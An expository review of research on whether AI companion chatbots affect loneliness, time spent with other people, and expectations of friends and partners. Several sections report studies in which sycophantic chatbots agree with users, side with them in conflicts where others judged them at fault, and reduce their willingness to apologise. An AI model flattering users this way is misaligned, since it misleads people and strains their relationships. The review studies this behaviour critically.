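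The differences between these groups were tiny at most. In a March 2025 version of the paper, people using either voice ended up 0.03 to 0.04 points less lonely than people using text, and people assigned personal topics ended up 0.03 points lonelier than people who chose their own. In a revised abstract, Fang and colleagues report no significant effects of the assigned conditions. The revised account is easier to defend because the earlier estimates adjusted for how long people talked. The expressive voice led people to talk longer, about six minutes a day compared with four for text, so comparing people who talked for the same amount of time undoes some of the balance that random assignment created.

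The trial's better-known finding is that people who spent more time with the chatbot ended the month lonelier, even after the researchers adjusted for how lonely they had been at the start. The coefficient was small (0.03 on the four-point scale). Participants chose whether to go beyond five minutes, and their daily averages ranged from one minute to nearly 28. Adjusting for loneliness at the start does not rule out the possibility that some people had a bad month, felt lonelier because of it and talked to ChatGPT more.

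Loneliness also fell very slightly across the whole sample. But every group had a chatbot, so Fang and colleagues could not tell whether the chatbot or something else, such as the time of year, was responsible. Everyone in the British trial also had a chatbot, and there was no detectable difference in social health between users of the warmer and colder versions.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) randomly assigned 183 Americans either to chat with Replika or to play the *New York Times* word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. The games made a good comparison because they were also a new activity that people did alone, with words, on a phone or computer. Among the 155 people who finished, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness (on a 20-question scale) or in satisfaction with their social lives.

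A trial with fewer than 80 people in each group has a good chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is about 0.45 SD or more. Most of the effects De Freitas and colleagues found were smaller than that. Guingrich and Graziano's result therefore counts against a large benefit or a large harm from three weeks of moderate use, but their trial could have missed a small effect in either direction.

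The Replika users reported a stronger wish for company than the word-game players after one and two weeks (about 1.9 against 1.5 on a five-point scale), but not after three. Guingrich and Graziano interpret this as a greater desire to connect with other people. However, their questions asked whether people wanted someone to talk to, support or company "right now", so some respondents may have had Replika in mind. Four weeks after the trial, only 22% of the Replika users who answered a follow-up survey said they had carried on chatting, while 62% of the players had kept up their word games.

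### A chatbot or a stranger?

In *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, Li, Folk and colleagues (2026) compared a companion chatbot with a human peer over two weeks. They randomly assigned 296 first-semester university students to three groups. One group texted a randomly chosen fellow first-year every day. Another texted Sam, a chatbot the researchers had designed to listen actively, validate feelings and express care. The third wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Students in both texting groups averaged eight to ten messages a day, according to PsyPost.

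Loneliness fell by about nine percent among students who texted a peer, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Gizmodo reports that students who texted Sam, a chatbot, improved somewhat, but UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that Sam was no more effective than writing in a journal. The nine percent is a change in raw scores, not standard deviations, so it can't be compared directly with the figures from other trials.

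This result seems to conflict with the 15-minute experiment, in which a chatbot did as well as a stranger. But that stranger was an online worker whom participants would never hear from again, whereas a fellow first-year may attend the same lectures and introduce them to friends. De Freitas suggests that human peers may have an advantage because they can lead to wider social networks. If so, the advantage should be smaller when the texting partner lives far away, which another trial could test.

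New students are also unusual because most have just left their old friends behind and are surrounded by people in the same position. A random peer may do more for them than for a 50-year-old with a settled social life. The students who texted Sam did not become lonelier than those who kept a journal, so the trial doesn't show that AI makes loneliness worse, though Fortune (2026) reports that a loneliness researcher cited it when warning that AI is about to do so. The students who texted Sam did miss out on a benefit they could have had from another person, which would matter if chatbots replaced such conversations.

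### A year or more

No trial has lasted a year, so the evidence over that span comes from people who chose to use a companion. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months to test whether changes in chatbot use predicted changes in loneliness, and the reverse.

Folk and Dunn's results depended on how they measured loneliness. On a single question about emotional isolation, increased use of chatbots for company predicted increased loneliness. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, feeling less connected predicted later increases in chatbot use, but chatbot use did not significantly predict feeling less connected. They conclude that loneliness may lead people to chatbots, which may then make them lonelier.

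The evidence for the two halves of that circle comes from different measures. A single question may detect a change in mood that a broad scale misses, and people can feel emotionally alone while having as many friends as before. But a single question is noisier, and researchers who try several analyses will sometimes find a pattern by chance. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution. An outside event such as a divorce could also cause both changes.

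*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Aalto University in Finland, used posts on the discussion site Reddit to study loneliness instead of asking people how they felt. The researchers looked for people who had written about "my Replika" and collected their posts from the year before and the year after each person first appeared in a Replika forum. Software trained on a forum for lonely people then estimated what share of the posts expressed loneliness.

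To find comparable people, the researchers built a model that estimated how likely someone was to use Replika, based on how often they posted, the words they used and how much distress their earlier posts expressed. They sorted everyone into narrow bands by this likelihood and compared people within the same band, a method called propensity score matching. After matching, they had 1,984 Replika users and three comparison groups of about 6,000 people each. One group posted about chatbots such as ChatGPT, another about voice assistants such as Alexa, and the third about films or cute animals, with no mention of AI.

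Language expressing loneliness was 63% to 106% more common among Replika users than the researchers expected from the comparison groups. Few posts express loneliness to begin with, so the increase was small in absolute terms. A second method, which subtracted the change in each comparison group from the change among Replika users, gave a difference of about half a percentage point, or roughly one extra lonely post in every 200. Language suggesting suicidal thoughts also increased relative to all three groups, by 0.6 to 1.4 percentage points.

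It is less clear that Replika users were getting lonelier. The paper's figures for average change suggest that lonely language hardly changed among them (+0.03), while it fell considerably in all three comparison groups (by 0.30 to 0.47). Replika may have kept people lonely who would otherwise have recovered, but matching alone can produce the same pattern. Film fans who resembled Replika users closely enough to be matched with them may have been having an unusually bad year, and people tend to return to normal after one. If Replika users were lonelier by disposition, they were already closer to their normal level, so their loneliness would have fallen less.

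The timing is another difficulty. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* says that interviewees had often turned to a companion during loneliness, grief or a break-up. Matching on the previous year's posts would miss a break-up that happened the week before someone downloaded the app. The period also began in January 2023, shortly before the upset over Replika's erotic roleplay. And joining a forum where people discuss loneliness gives someone more occasions to write about it.

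The 18 interviews cannot show how common any effect is, but they show how the same app can both help and disappoint. One man prepared for a conversation with a friend by practising with a fictional character who resembled her. Another user said that a companion had advised looking for more people to talk to, even though there was nobody around. A third had come to feel that "Replika is enough for me" and no longer saw the need for friends.

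### Do people with few friends fare worse?

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,131 American users of Character.AI, half of whom had used it for over a year. Their Stanford University study, *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour*. Its measure of well-being combined six questions. Only one was about loneliness, and the others covered topics such as life satisfaction and belonging.

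People who used Character.AI mainly for companionship had lower well-being than people who used it just as intensively for other reasons (standardised coefficient −0.48, 95% confidence interval −0.70 to −0.25). The gap was wider among those who used it heavily or confided in it more. Yet among all users, heavier use was associated with higher well-being (coefficient 0.27). Everyone answered a single survey, so unhappy people may have been more likely to seek companionship from the chatbot and to confide in it a great deal.

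People with fewer close friends and relatives had lower well-being, and they were slightly more likely to use Character.AI mainly for companionship. But Zhang and colleagues tested whether companionship was linked to a larger drop in well-being for them than for people with many friends, and found no meaningful difference.

Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports that intense use went with poor well-being among people with small networks. In the model from the paper it summarizes, however, heavy use was linked to higher well-being, and the link was stronger for people with smaller networks. The coefficient was 0.25 for someone with an average network, about 0.36 for someone whose network was one standard deviation smaller, and about 0.14 for someone with a larger network.

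Zhang and colleagues point out that, in the same numbers, friends made less difference to the well-being of heavy users. They suggest that heavy use may weaken the benefits of friendship. Heavy use could equally make up for some of what isolated people lack, and one survey isn't enough to determine which explanation is right.

### Why relief may not add up

A companion can relieve loneliness every evening without making someone less lonely by the end of the month. Zhang, one of the Stanford researchers, calls AI companionship a "social snack". If a conversation lowers loneliness by 0.25 SD for two hours of a 16-hour day, the person's average for the day falls by only about 0.03 SD, which is too little for any of these trials to detect. If each conversation has no effect by the next day, as the week-long experiment suggests, a hundred of them will reduce general loneliness no more than one.

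Loneliness also depends on the company people have. A chatbot can make someone feel heard, but they still have nobody to help them move house or sit with them in hospital. For the relief to last, the conversations would have to change something else, for instance by giving the user the confidence to ring an old friend. They could also make the loneliness worse if they replaced that call. The conversations may help some people and harm others, and a trial could then find an average effect of zero.

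None of the randomised trials found that a companion left people lonelier than those who had no chatbot. The evidence that companions deepen loneliness comes from people who chose to use them, or to use them heavily, so selection effects are hard to rule out. But participants in the trials were asked to use a companion for only five to fifteen minutes a day, so the results cannot show what happens to someone who talks to one for three hours every night. Short daily use is probably close to harmless for most adults, at least for a few weeks, but the effects of heavy use over years remain uncertain.

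### Who seems to benefit

People who feel lonely now and use a chatbot that responds with some warmth are the most likely to benefit in the short term. In the week-long experiment, people who sent more messages had slightly larger drops in loneliness. De Freitas and colleagues also found that nearly a fifth of Replika's app reviews mentioned loneliness. These reviewers gave the app 4.7 stars on average, compared with 4.0 from everyone else. They may well have felt better, but lonely people who found Replika useless may not have stayed long enough to write a review.

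People who see a chatbot as humanlike also tend to think it does them good. In Guingrich and Graziano's trial, those who thought Replika had more of a mind were much more likely to say it had helped their relationships with friends and family (a correlation of 0.71 by the final day). But they did not score differently on a separate questionnaire about their social lives. They may have noticed a real benefit that the questionnaire missed, or they may have given Replika credit because they liked it.

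There is only weak evidence that the most vulnerable people react most strongly to AI companions. Guingrich and Graziano identified 31 Replika users who were lonelier and more neurotic than the other 47 in their study, with more mental health problems and lower self-esteem. These 31 reported no greater impact on their relationships, good or bad, than the others did. With so few people, the study could have detected only a large difference.

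Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots and found that the amount of use did not directly predict loneliness. Neuroticism, social network size and problematic use predicted it better. The researchers identified seven types of user. Some users gained social confidence, while others risked becoming more isolated. As in the Stanford survey, these differences could be selection effects.

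None of the trials recruited people because they were isolated. A widower who seldom leaves the house has less to lose from talking to a chatbot than a student who lives among possible friends, and he may have more to gain. He might also come to rely on it more. Trials with online workers and first-year students are a poor guide to which would happen.

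## Do people who use AI companions see less of other people?

Heavy users of AI companions report spending slightly less time with other people, but researchers haven't established that the companions are the cause. In the most informative experiment so far, people gave up AI assistants for two weeks and saw somewhat more of other people. But most of them had been using AI for work and everyday tasks, so the result is weak evidence about companionship.

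### Two hypotheses

According to the social displacement hypothesis, people who put time and effort into a technology have less left for other people. A student who spends an hour after dinner with a chatbot can't spend that hour with a friend. Displacement can also work through motivation. If the chatbot has already satisfied the student's wish to talk, they may not call anyone even with the rest of the evening free.

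The rival hypothesis is that people use AI companions in addition to human company, not in place of it. Time with a companion may replace time spent watching television, and a person with few friends may get company that nobody else was offering. A companion could also lead to more human contact if people use it to rehearse difficult conversations or gain confidence from it.

Different hypotheses could be true of different people. Researchers can't decide between them using loneliness scores alone, because someone can feel less lonely while seeing fewer people. They also have to measure how much people see each other.

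### The internet paradox

Researchers asked the same question about the internet in the 1990s. Robert Kraut of Carnegie Mellon University and colleagues gave families in Pittsburgh a computer and internet access, and followed them through their first one to two years online. *Internet paradox* (1998) reports on 169 people in 73 households. Those who used the internet more came to talk less with their families at home. Their social circles shrank, and they became lonelier and more depressed. This was a paradox because they used the internet largely to communicate, which usually does people good.

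Most of these negative effects had dissipated when Kraut, Kiesler and colleagues (2001) followed up 208 people from the original families in *Internet Paradox Revisited*. *Internet Evolution and Social Impact* (Kiesler, Kraut and colleagues, 2001) reports that only a link between internet use and stress remained, and that heavier use in the later period was associated with falling depression.

The same team followed more than 400 people who had recently bought a computer or a television. Over a year, those who used the internet more came to see slightly more of their friends and family face to face. As people in this group got online, watching television was the only home activity that declined overall. But heavier use went with less loneliness among extraverts and more among introverts, a pattern the researchers call "rich get richer".

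This history is a reason not to put too much weight on studies of people's first year or two with a technology, but it doesn't show that AI companions will turn out equally well. Kiesler and colleagues suggest that using the internet may have disrupted the families' existing relationships because few of their friends and relatives were online when the first study began. The internet became more useful for keeping in touch as more people joined it, whereas a chatbot doesn't become a better way to reach friends when they start using chatbots too.

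The team had planned to run a randomised experiment by offering half of the computer buyers free internet access. Within six months, 84% of the other half had got online anyway. Researchers who want a comparison group without AI now face a similar problem.

### A year with Character.AI

The most detailed long-term evidence on whether AI companions displace time with other people comes from *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), by the Stanford-led team that surveyed Character.AI users about their well-being. The team surveyed 1,182 American users, then surveyed 439 of them again about 12 months later. They measured how intensively people engaged with chatbots with seven questions, such as how long they chatted each day, whether chatting was part of their routine and how sorry they would be to lose it. In the second survey, they also asked how much time people had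 spent with others in person each day over the past week.

Intensive users tended to remain intensive users. They were also more likely than others to be using chatbots for companionship a year later, even after the researchers controlled for how much they used them that way at the start. Some people who begin using chatbots heavily for other reasons may therefore gradually come to use them for companionship.

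Zhang and colleagues found that people who engaged more intensively with chatbots at follow-up spent less time with others in person. The standardised coefficient was −0.17, which means that people one standard deviation higher in intensity spent, on average, 0.17 standard deviations less time with others. People who spent more time with others in person had higher well-being (0.14), after adjustment for their well-being a year earlier. The results were similar when companionship use or self-disclosure replaced intensity in the analysis.

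To estimate how much lower well-being is linked to chatbot use through time with other people, the two coefficients can be multiplied:

−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02

If two users were otherwise similar, but one was average in intensity of use and the other was one standard deviation above average, the heavier user would be at about the 43rd percentile for time spent with others in person and, as a result, at about the 49th percentile for well-being. The difference in well-being is about 0.03 of a point on the survey's seven-point scale, which averages six questions. The same difference would appear if one in five heavy users answered one question one point lower and no other answers changed.

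In their abstract, Zhang and colleagues say that the link between chatbot engagement and lower well-being was "mainly explained" by less time with people in person. Their figures suggest a smaller role. The total link for intensity was about −0.08, and −0.06 remained after accounting for time in person. Time in person therefore accounts for less than a third of the link, even though the remainder was no longer statistically significant.

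The −0.17 is more relevant than the effect on well-being to whether people see less of each other, but it doesn't show that chatbots reduced anyone's social life. For this part of the analysis, Zhang and colleagues measured chatbot use, time in person and well-being in the same follow-up survey. They hadn't asked about time in person at the start, so they can't tell whether it had fallen. Their question about it also counted time with colleagues. Someone who had lost an office job would probably see fewer people, feel worse and have more time for Character.AI, which would produce the same pattern even if chatbots hadn't replaced any time with people.

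The link between company and well-being is partly built into the survey, because three of its six well-being questions concern loneliness, belonging and social support. The researchers also checked whether their results depended on measuring engagement at follow-up, by using various mixtures of engagement in the first and second surveys instead. The link between engagement and well-being stayed negative but weakened as they gave more weight to the first survey. This is compatible with chatbots having a recent effect, but also with people's current circumstances affecting both their chatbot use and their mood.

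63% of the original participants did not return, nearly all because they had left the platform that recruited them. Those who returned had been less happy at the start and had used chatbots less intensively than those who dropped out. Zhang and colleagues adjusted for these differences, but the adjustment cannot show what happened to the people who dropped out.

### What users say, and what students expect

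*Companion-oriented AI chatbot use and loneliness among Chinese emerging adults* (Xiao, 2026) reports a survey of 843 people aged 18 to 29 who had recently used a companion app. Those who used AI more for company were much more likely to say it had replaced time with friends and family (a correlation of 0.44), but they reported seeing friends and family only slightly less often (−0.11).

Some of this gap probably comes from the wording of the questions. One was whether people had cut down on meeting others "because I often chat with AI", which someone who rarely chats with AI could hardly agree with. But a count of weekly meetings would miss an evening that ended early because someone wanted to get back to a chatbot. Xiao treats the answers as people's perceptions and does not claim to have measured a loss of contact.

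*The Dual Impact of AI Emotional Intelligence on Users*, a study in *Psychology & Marketing*, has attracted much stronger claims. Shaphali Gupta, Sumit Saxena and Sonia Kataria asked 167 students to imagine feeling lonely and talking to a chatbot. Half read about an empathetic chatbot and half about a more generic one. Petrova (2026) reports in *Emotionally intelligent AI chatbots improve mental health but destroy real-world social ties* that those who read about the empathetic chatbot expected better psychological well-being but weaker social connections. In a second experiment, with 350 students, both differences were larger when students imagined the chatbot sitting beside them through augmented reality, which overlays digital images on a view of the room.

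The researchers attribute both results to how close students expected to feel to the chatbot. But they measured expectations after an imaginary conversation, so they could not have observed a real friendship weakening. The students may simply share the common belief that people who confide in software neglect their friends.

The team also collected online comments about Replika. At least some users feel that it takes time away from their friends. One wrote, "I am hardly left with any time to talk to my friends", as reported in *Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections* (Petrova, 2026).

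### Two weeks without AI

A better way to test displacement is to take AI away from people who already use it. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. A browser extension blocked the main AI services and checked whether people had used ChatGPT on other devices.

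People who gave up AI for two weeks reported more frequent in-person interactions (by 0.18 SD) and somewhat less loneliness (by 0.10 SD) than the one-day group. In daily surveys, they also reported interacting with more people. According to the abstract, they spent more time socialising too, but the average difference was not statistically significant (0.13 SD, p = 0.077), although it grew over the two weeks. They did not spend detectably more or less time working.

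Few of these people had been using ChatGPT as a companion. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84% of them, and only 3% of the topics in the conversations the researchers collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. When asked what had changed, about 8% mentioned turning to people when they would otherwise have asked AI, such as by asking family members for recipes or brainstorming with colleagues, and 19% described seeking more interaction generally. However, 42% said their social interactions had changed little or not at all.

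AI may displace human contact even when people don't use it for company. A man who asks ChatGPT how long to roast a chicken has one less reason to call his mother, and they might have gone on to talk about other things. A study comparing companion users with people who use AI only for practical tasks would miss this displacement, because it could affect both groups.

The experiment has several limitations. Participants knew which group they were in, so they may have expected a break from technology to improve their social lives and answered accordingly. Those who gave up AI for two weeks could also earn an $80 bonus, while the one-day group could earn less than $6. More people dropped out of the one-day group (26% against 14%), although Zhao and colleagues got similar results when they adjusted for this. A two-week break may also prompt people to make plans they wouldn't keep up for a year.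 Still, the two-week group remained less lonely than the one-day group two weeks after the experiment ended, when participants were free to use AI again.

Trials that give people a chatbot have found less effect on their social lives. In Guingrich and Graziano's three-week trial, Replika users and word-game players gave similar answers about whether their daily activity had helped or harmed their relationships. Ibrahim and colleagues' trial of sycophantic chatbots also found no detectable change in the time people spent with others. One reason may be that new users haven't had time to stop asking other people for help. Zhao and colleagues found that giving up AI reduced loneliness more among people with older ChatGPT accounts. How much time they spent on it each day made no detectable difference.

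### Practising for conversations with people

Some people use AI to prepare for human company. De Freitas cites a survey in which 18% of teenagers used AI companions to practise social interactions. A similar share of adult companion users in Rainie and Husser's poll had roleplayed situations they might face. Rehearsal is therefore fairly common but far from the main use, and it would have to help these people a good deal to offset even a small drop in how much other users see people.

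*Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026) presents evidence that practice with AI can improve how people express empathy. Participants had three four-minute conversations in which they comforted an AI that played someone in need of support. Between conversations, some received feedback from an AI coach, some watched short videos by a human coach, some had both, and a comparison group had neither. But a friend in distress may be harder to comfort than a chatbot playing one.

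In *Does AI Coaching Prepare us for Workplace Negotiations?* (2025), participants who had rehearsed with AI said that a useful practice partner would have to challenge and frustrate them, as a real manager might. They also said that people can panic or freeze in a real negotiation, however well they have prepared. A chatbot trained to be agreeable may give people confidence without much practice at handling a refusal.

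In a six-week study that De Freitas describes, students who used an AI companion felt more connected to their university than students who received nothing. This is the most direct evidence that a companion can strengthen users' other ties, but it doesn't show whether another regular activity would have worked as well. Students can also feel more connected to a university without seeing more of the people there.

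## Does talking to AI change what people expect of friends and partners?

AI could change a friendship even if the friends see each other as often as before. In the best experiment on this question, people discussed their lives with a chatbot for three weeks. Those whose chatbot agreed with them ended up slightly less satisfied with their human company than those whose chatbot stayed neutral, although both groups spent about the same amount of time with other people. The experiment doesn't show that using a chatbot makes people less satisfied with their friends than not using one.

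### How a chatbot could raise the standard

Getting another person to understand you usually takes work. Someone who wants to talk about a row with their boss has to find a friend with a free half hour, explain who everyone is, and perhaps hear that the boss had a point. They will also have to listen to the friend's troubles another time. Talking to a chatbot requires almost none of this. People who get used to feeling understood so easily may start to compare their friends with the chatbot and find them slow or unsympathetic, even if those friends listen as well as ever.

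For talking to AI to change what people expect of friends and partners, they must first get something from a chatbot that they would normally look for in a friend. They must then expect friends to be harder work, and become less satisfied with them. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, tested each step in five studies with 3,075 American adults.

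All the chatbots in these studies ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The sycophantic version had instructions to agree with users and support their views. The neutral version offered several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. Because language models tend to agree with users anyway, the researchers ran the neutral version's replies through the model a second time to remove any validating language.

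### What people want and what they get

In the first study, 228 people described a personal situation they wanted advice on, then rated how important it would be to receive four kinds of support from either someone close to them or an AI. In the second study, 391 people discussed such a situation with the sycophantic or the neutral chatbot and rated the support it gave them.

| Kind of support | How much more people wanted it from someone close than from AI | How much more of it the sycophantic chatbot gave than the neutral one |
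|---|---|---|
| Emotional (understanding and care) | 0.77 SD | 0.54 SD |
| Esteem (validation and recognition of strengths) | 0.64 SD | 0.73 SD |
| Certainty about what to do | 0.29 SD | 0.39 SD |
| Practical advice and new perspectives | No detectable difference | No detectable difference |

People wanted emotional support and esteem mainly from those close to them, and the sycophantic chatbot outdid the neutral one most clearly in providing these. But nobody in the second study rated a conversation with a real friend, so the results don't show that the chatbot was as good as a friend.

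The third study tested whether this support affects what people expect from a friend. The researchers asked 592 people to name someone they usually go to for advice, such as a friend, relative or partner. After talking to one of the two chatbots, participants predicted how a conversation with that person about the same situation would go. Those who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot expected it to take more effort to make that person understand them (d = 0.18). They also felt more strongly that they had already talked about the situation enough (d = 0.26).

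The effect on expected effort is small, and the evidence for it is moderate (p = 0.03). Participants were also predicting how a conversation would go, and it might have gone better than they feared. Both effects were slightly larger when the confidant was a friend or relative, so expectations of romantic partners may be less affected.

The sense of having talked enough could matter more than the expected effort. Someone who has already discussed a problem with a chatbot may not bring it up at dinner. Their partner then has no chance to be understanding, and may not know there was a problem.

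### Three weeks of agreement

In the fourth study, Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, a "challenging" one that questioned their views, or no chatbot. Those assigned a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks about topics such as relationships, careers and personal habits. The table compares the sycophantic group with the neutral group.

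| Measure | Sycophantic group compared with neutral group |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction with real-world social interactions | Lower: 5.51 against 5.70 out of 7 (0.20 SD) |
| Time spent with other people | No detectable difference |
| Feeling understood by other people | No detectable difference |
| How much more understood people felt by other people than by the chatbot | Smaller gap: 0.13 points against 0.56 (0.25 SD) |
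| Preference for close friends and family over the chatbot as advisers | Weaker by 0.37 points out of 7 (0.19 SD) |

The drop in satisfaction was small, and both groups were fairly satisfied, with averages well above the midpoint of 4. The researchers had planned to measure satisfaction, but only as an exploratory outcome. Of their four main outcomes, only the preference for human advisers clearly differed between the groups. The other three were feeling understood by people, intellectual humility, and a tendency to rate oneself above others.

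The results fit the idea of a raised standard fairly well. The two groups felt about equally understood by other people, so most of the narrowing in the gap between people and the chatbot must have come from how well they thought the chatbot understood them. In a statistical model, the narrower gap accounted for 41% of the difference in satisfaction, while feeling understood by the chatbot did not explain the difference on its own. People seem to have been less satisfied when they felt the chatbot understood them almost as well as their friends did.

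But the researchers randomly assigned the chatbots, not the gap, so the model can't prove that the gap caused the dissatisfaction. People who had a disappointing week with their friends might have rated those friends as less understanding, which would also narrow the gap.

Another possibility is that some conversations with friends really did go worse. The sycophantic chatbot's advice was more self-focused and less considerate of others than the other chatbots' advice, and people in that group reported stronger intentions to follow it. Acting on such advice may have made their friends less pleasant to talk to. Ibrahim and colleagues tested a related explanation, that people simply came away with a lower opinion of their friends, in an extra experiment with 1,099 people. A single conversation with the sycophantic chatbot did not make people blame the other person in a conflict more, or consider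 that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral one. This counts against that explanation, though twelve conversations might have had an effect that one didn't.

The shift in whom people wanted to ask for advice appeared early in the three-week study and persisted. This looks more like a quick adjustment than a gradual drift, but the study was too short to show whether the shift would later grow or fade. The effects were not concentrated among people with weak social ties, so people with many good friends may be no less affected.

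### Compared with no chatbot

These effects are all differences between the sycophantic chatbot and the neutral one, so they don't show how either compares with having no chatbot. The study included a no-AI group, but its members filled in only the first and last surveys, not the ones during the three weeks that measured satisfaction with social interactions. In the one comparison with this group that the main text reports, using any of the chatbots had a "suggestive small positive effect" on well-being.

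The sycophantic chatbot may therefore have lowered people's satisfaction, or the neutral one may have raised it, perhaps by helping people see a friend's side of things. Some coverage has missed this ambiguity, including the newsletter technosapiens, whose *New study* reported that people "in the AI condition" became less satisfied with human interactions, as if the result applied to AI users in general.

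The Replika trial by Guingrich and Graziano had a comparison group without AI and found no difference in social satisfaction, but the trial was probably too small to detect a difference of 0.20 standard deviations.

The neutral chatbot was also unlike the ones most people use, because the researchers had to remove GPT-4o's usual agreement. The trial is most useful to developers deciding how agreeable a chatbot should be, and less useful for predicting what would happen if people stopped using chatbots altogether.

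Many users would probably choose the agreeable version. In the fifth study, 500 people had a short conversation with each of the three chatbots, without being told which was which, and picked the one they would most want to keep talking to. The sycophantic chatbot was the choice of 54.6%, compared with a third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

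Each of those conversations lasted only three turns, and first impressions may change. In the British trial by Kirk and colleagues, people felt less understood by their chatbot as the weeks went by, especially if the chatbot was warm. In the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, by contrast, feelings of being understood rose slightly over three weeks, and rose faster in the sycophantic group. Their participants chose their own topics and talked every other day, whereas the British participants talked every weekday on an assigned subject, so boredom may explain part of the disagreement. The trials also used different models.

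### Making up after a quarrel

After an argument, someone who hears from a chatbot that they did nothing wrong may expect the other person to apologise first, and wait for them to do so.

Chatbots often side with the user when other people would not. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 11 leading AI models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had voted against the poster in every case. On average, the models took the poster's side in 51% of cases. Reddit users are hardly impartial, but the researchers reached similar conclusions when they compared the models with paid online workers.

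The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined they had behaved badly in one of four situations and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people spent eight turns discussing a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or criticised their actions.

People who received the endorsement were less willing to apologise, try to improve the situation or change their behaviour. Their willingness was 28% and 21% lower in the imagined situations and 10% lower in the real ones, where the difference was about half a point on a seven-point scale. They were also more convinced that they had been right, by 25% in the real conflicts. In letters that participants wrote to the other person, 50% of those who had received the endorsement apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those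 who had received criticism.

Cheng and colleagues' comparison chatbot was critical, while the one in the three-week trial was neutral. Part of the difference Cheng and colleagues found may have come from criticism making people more apologetic. They had tried neutral replies, but readers often took them as approval. In their extra experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues did use a neutral chatbot and found no change in blame or perspective-taking. They measured different outcomes, so their result doesn't contradict Cheng and colleagues' finding, but it's still unclear how much of that effect came from agreement and how much from criticism.

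A flattering friend might have the same influence as a flattering chatbot. In one experiment, researchers told some participants that a person had written a flattering reply and told others that an AI had written it. People trusted the supposed human more, but the reply affected their judgement by about the same amount either way.

Chatbots may differ from friends in that people don't expect them to take sides. Participants often called the sycophantic replies "objective" or "fair", and the replies had more influence on those who considered the adviser objective. Most people know that their best friend is likely to defend them and can allow for that, but they may not do the same with a chatbot.

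Cheng and colleagues measured what people intended to do after a single reply or conversation. They did not follow up to see whether anyone apologised or whether any friendships suffered. Someone who is still annoyed after the conversation may well contact the other person a couple of days later.

### Is intimacy with AI like intimacy with a partner?

Some people who have a close relationship with an AI describe it much as others describe their relationship with a partner. *The Imitation of Intimacy* (Masterson, Ye and colleagues, 2026), a University of Michigan study, surveyed 50 people in an intimate relationship with a chatbot, 50 with a long-distance partner and 50 with a partner nearby. On a seven-point scale of intimacy, the chatbot users averaged 5.70, compared with 6.16 for the long-distance group and 6.18 for the nearby group. The chatbot users' average was roughly half a standard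 deviation lower, but still high.

The researchers also concluded that chatbots can be about as satisfying as human partners. However, their analysis adjusted for intimacy, which was lower among the chatbot users. It shows that people who felt equally intimate were about equally satisfied, not that the two kinds of relationship are equally satisfying on average. The researchers dropped a question about love from their satisfaction scale because the answers didn't fit well with the rest. They also recruited only people who already described their relationship with a chatbot as intimate, which excluded anyone who had tried one and found it unfulfilling.

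Of the 50 chatbot users, 27 were interested in making the relationship physical. Some wanted the chatbot to have a body or to follow them around in real life. These people evidently still wanted things from a companion that text could not give them, which is some evidence that they had not lowered their expectations to suit the chatbot.

Experiments on first conversations have produced conflicting results on whether it matters that people know they are talking to AI. Kleinert and colleagues (2026) found in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* that AI created more closeness than human strangers did, but only when participants thought the AI was human. In *10 Questions to Fall in Love with ChatGPT* (2025), an AI wrote all the replies, and participants' beliefs about whether they came from a person or an AI did not significantly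 affect closeness or romantic interest. Participants responded instead to how good and how humanlike the replies seemed. Both studies provide limited evidence about marriage, where people know who they are talking to and have years of shared history.

### Jealousy and infidelity

Whether an AI romance counts as infidelity depends partly on what a couple has agreed, and many couples have probably never thought to discuss chatbots. A wife might see her husband's flirtation with a chatbot as harmless fiction or as an affair, and she might mind the secrecy more than the flirting.

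*Friends, Lovers or Nothing*, a 2020 study of sex robots and robots that offered platonic love, measured jealousy of the robot separately from dislike of a partner's using one. The second measure included the statement "I alone should take care of this kind of needs for my partner". Someone could agree with that about sex but disagree about conversation. Someone could also want the robot gone without feeling jealous of it, perhaps because it cost too much.

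A general dislike of the technology can also look like jealousy. *Investigating the differences between females perceive same-gender and heterogender sex robots*, from 2022, describes earlier work in which women with negative attitudes towards robots were more upset by the idea of a partner having sex with one. But it also notes that women who like robots might be jealous too. If a poll's only question is whether an AI romance is cheating, the result would combine moral disapproval, jealousy and distaste for chatbots in one figure.

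These studies are a weak guide to chatbots because they were about machines with bodies, which few couples have had at home. A chatbot is already on the phone and easy to hide. An AI romance may feel more like an affair by text message, though there is no other person the partner could leave for.

Privacy could be a particular source of conflict, because a partner might see it as secrecy. In the Michigan survey, only the chatbot users brought up privacy without being asked, and they saw it as an advantage. One called the chatbot a "private support tool". Users can also be uncertain about the rules. Manoli and colleagues found that people who had relationships with chatbots struggled to reconcile those relationships with social norms.

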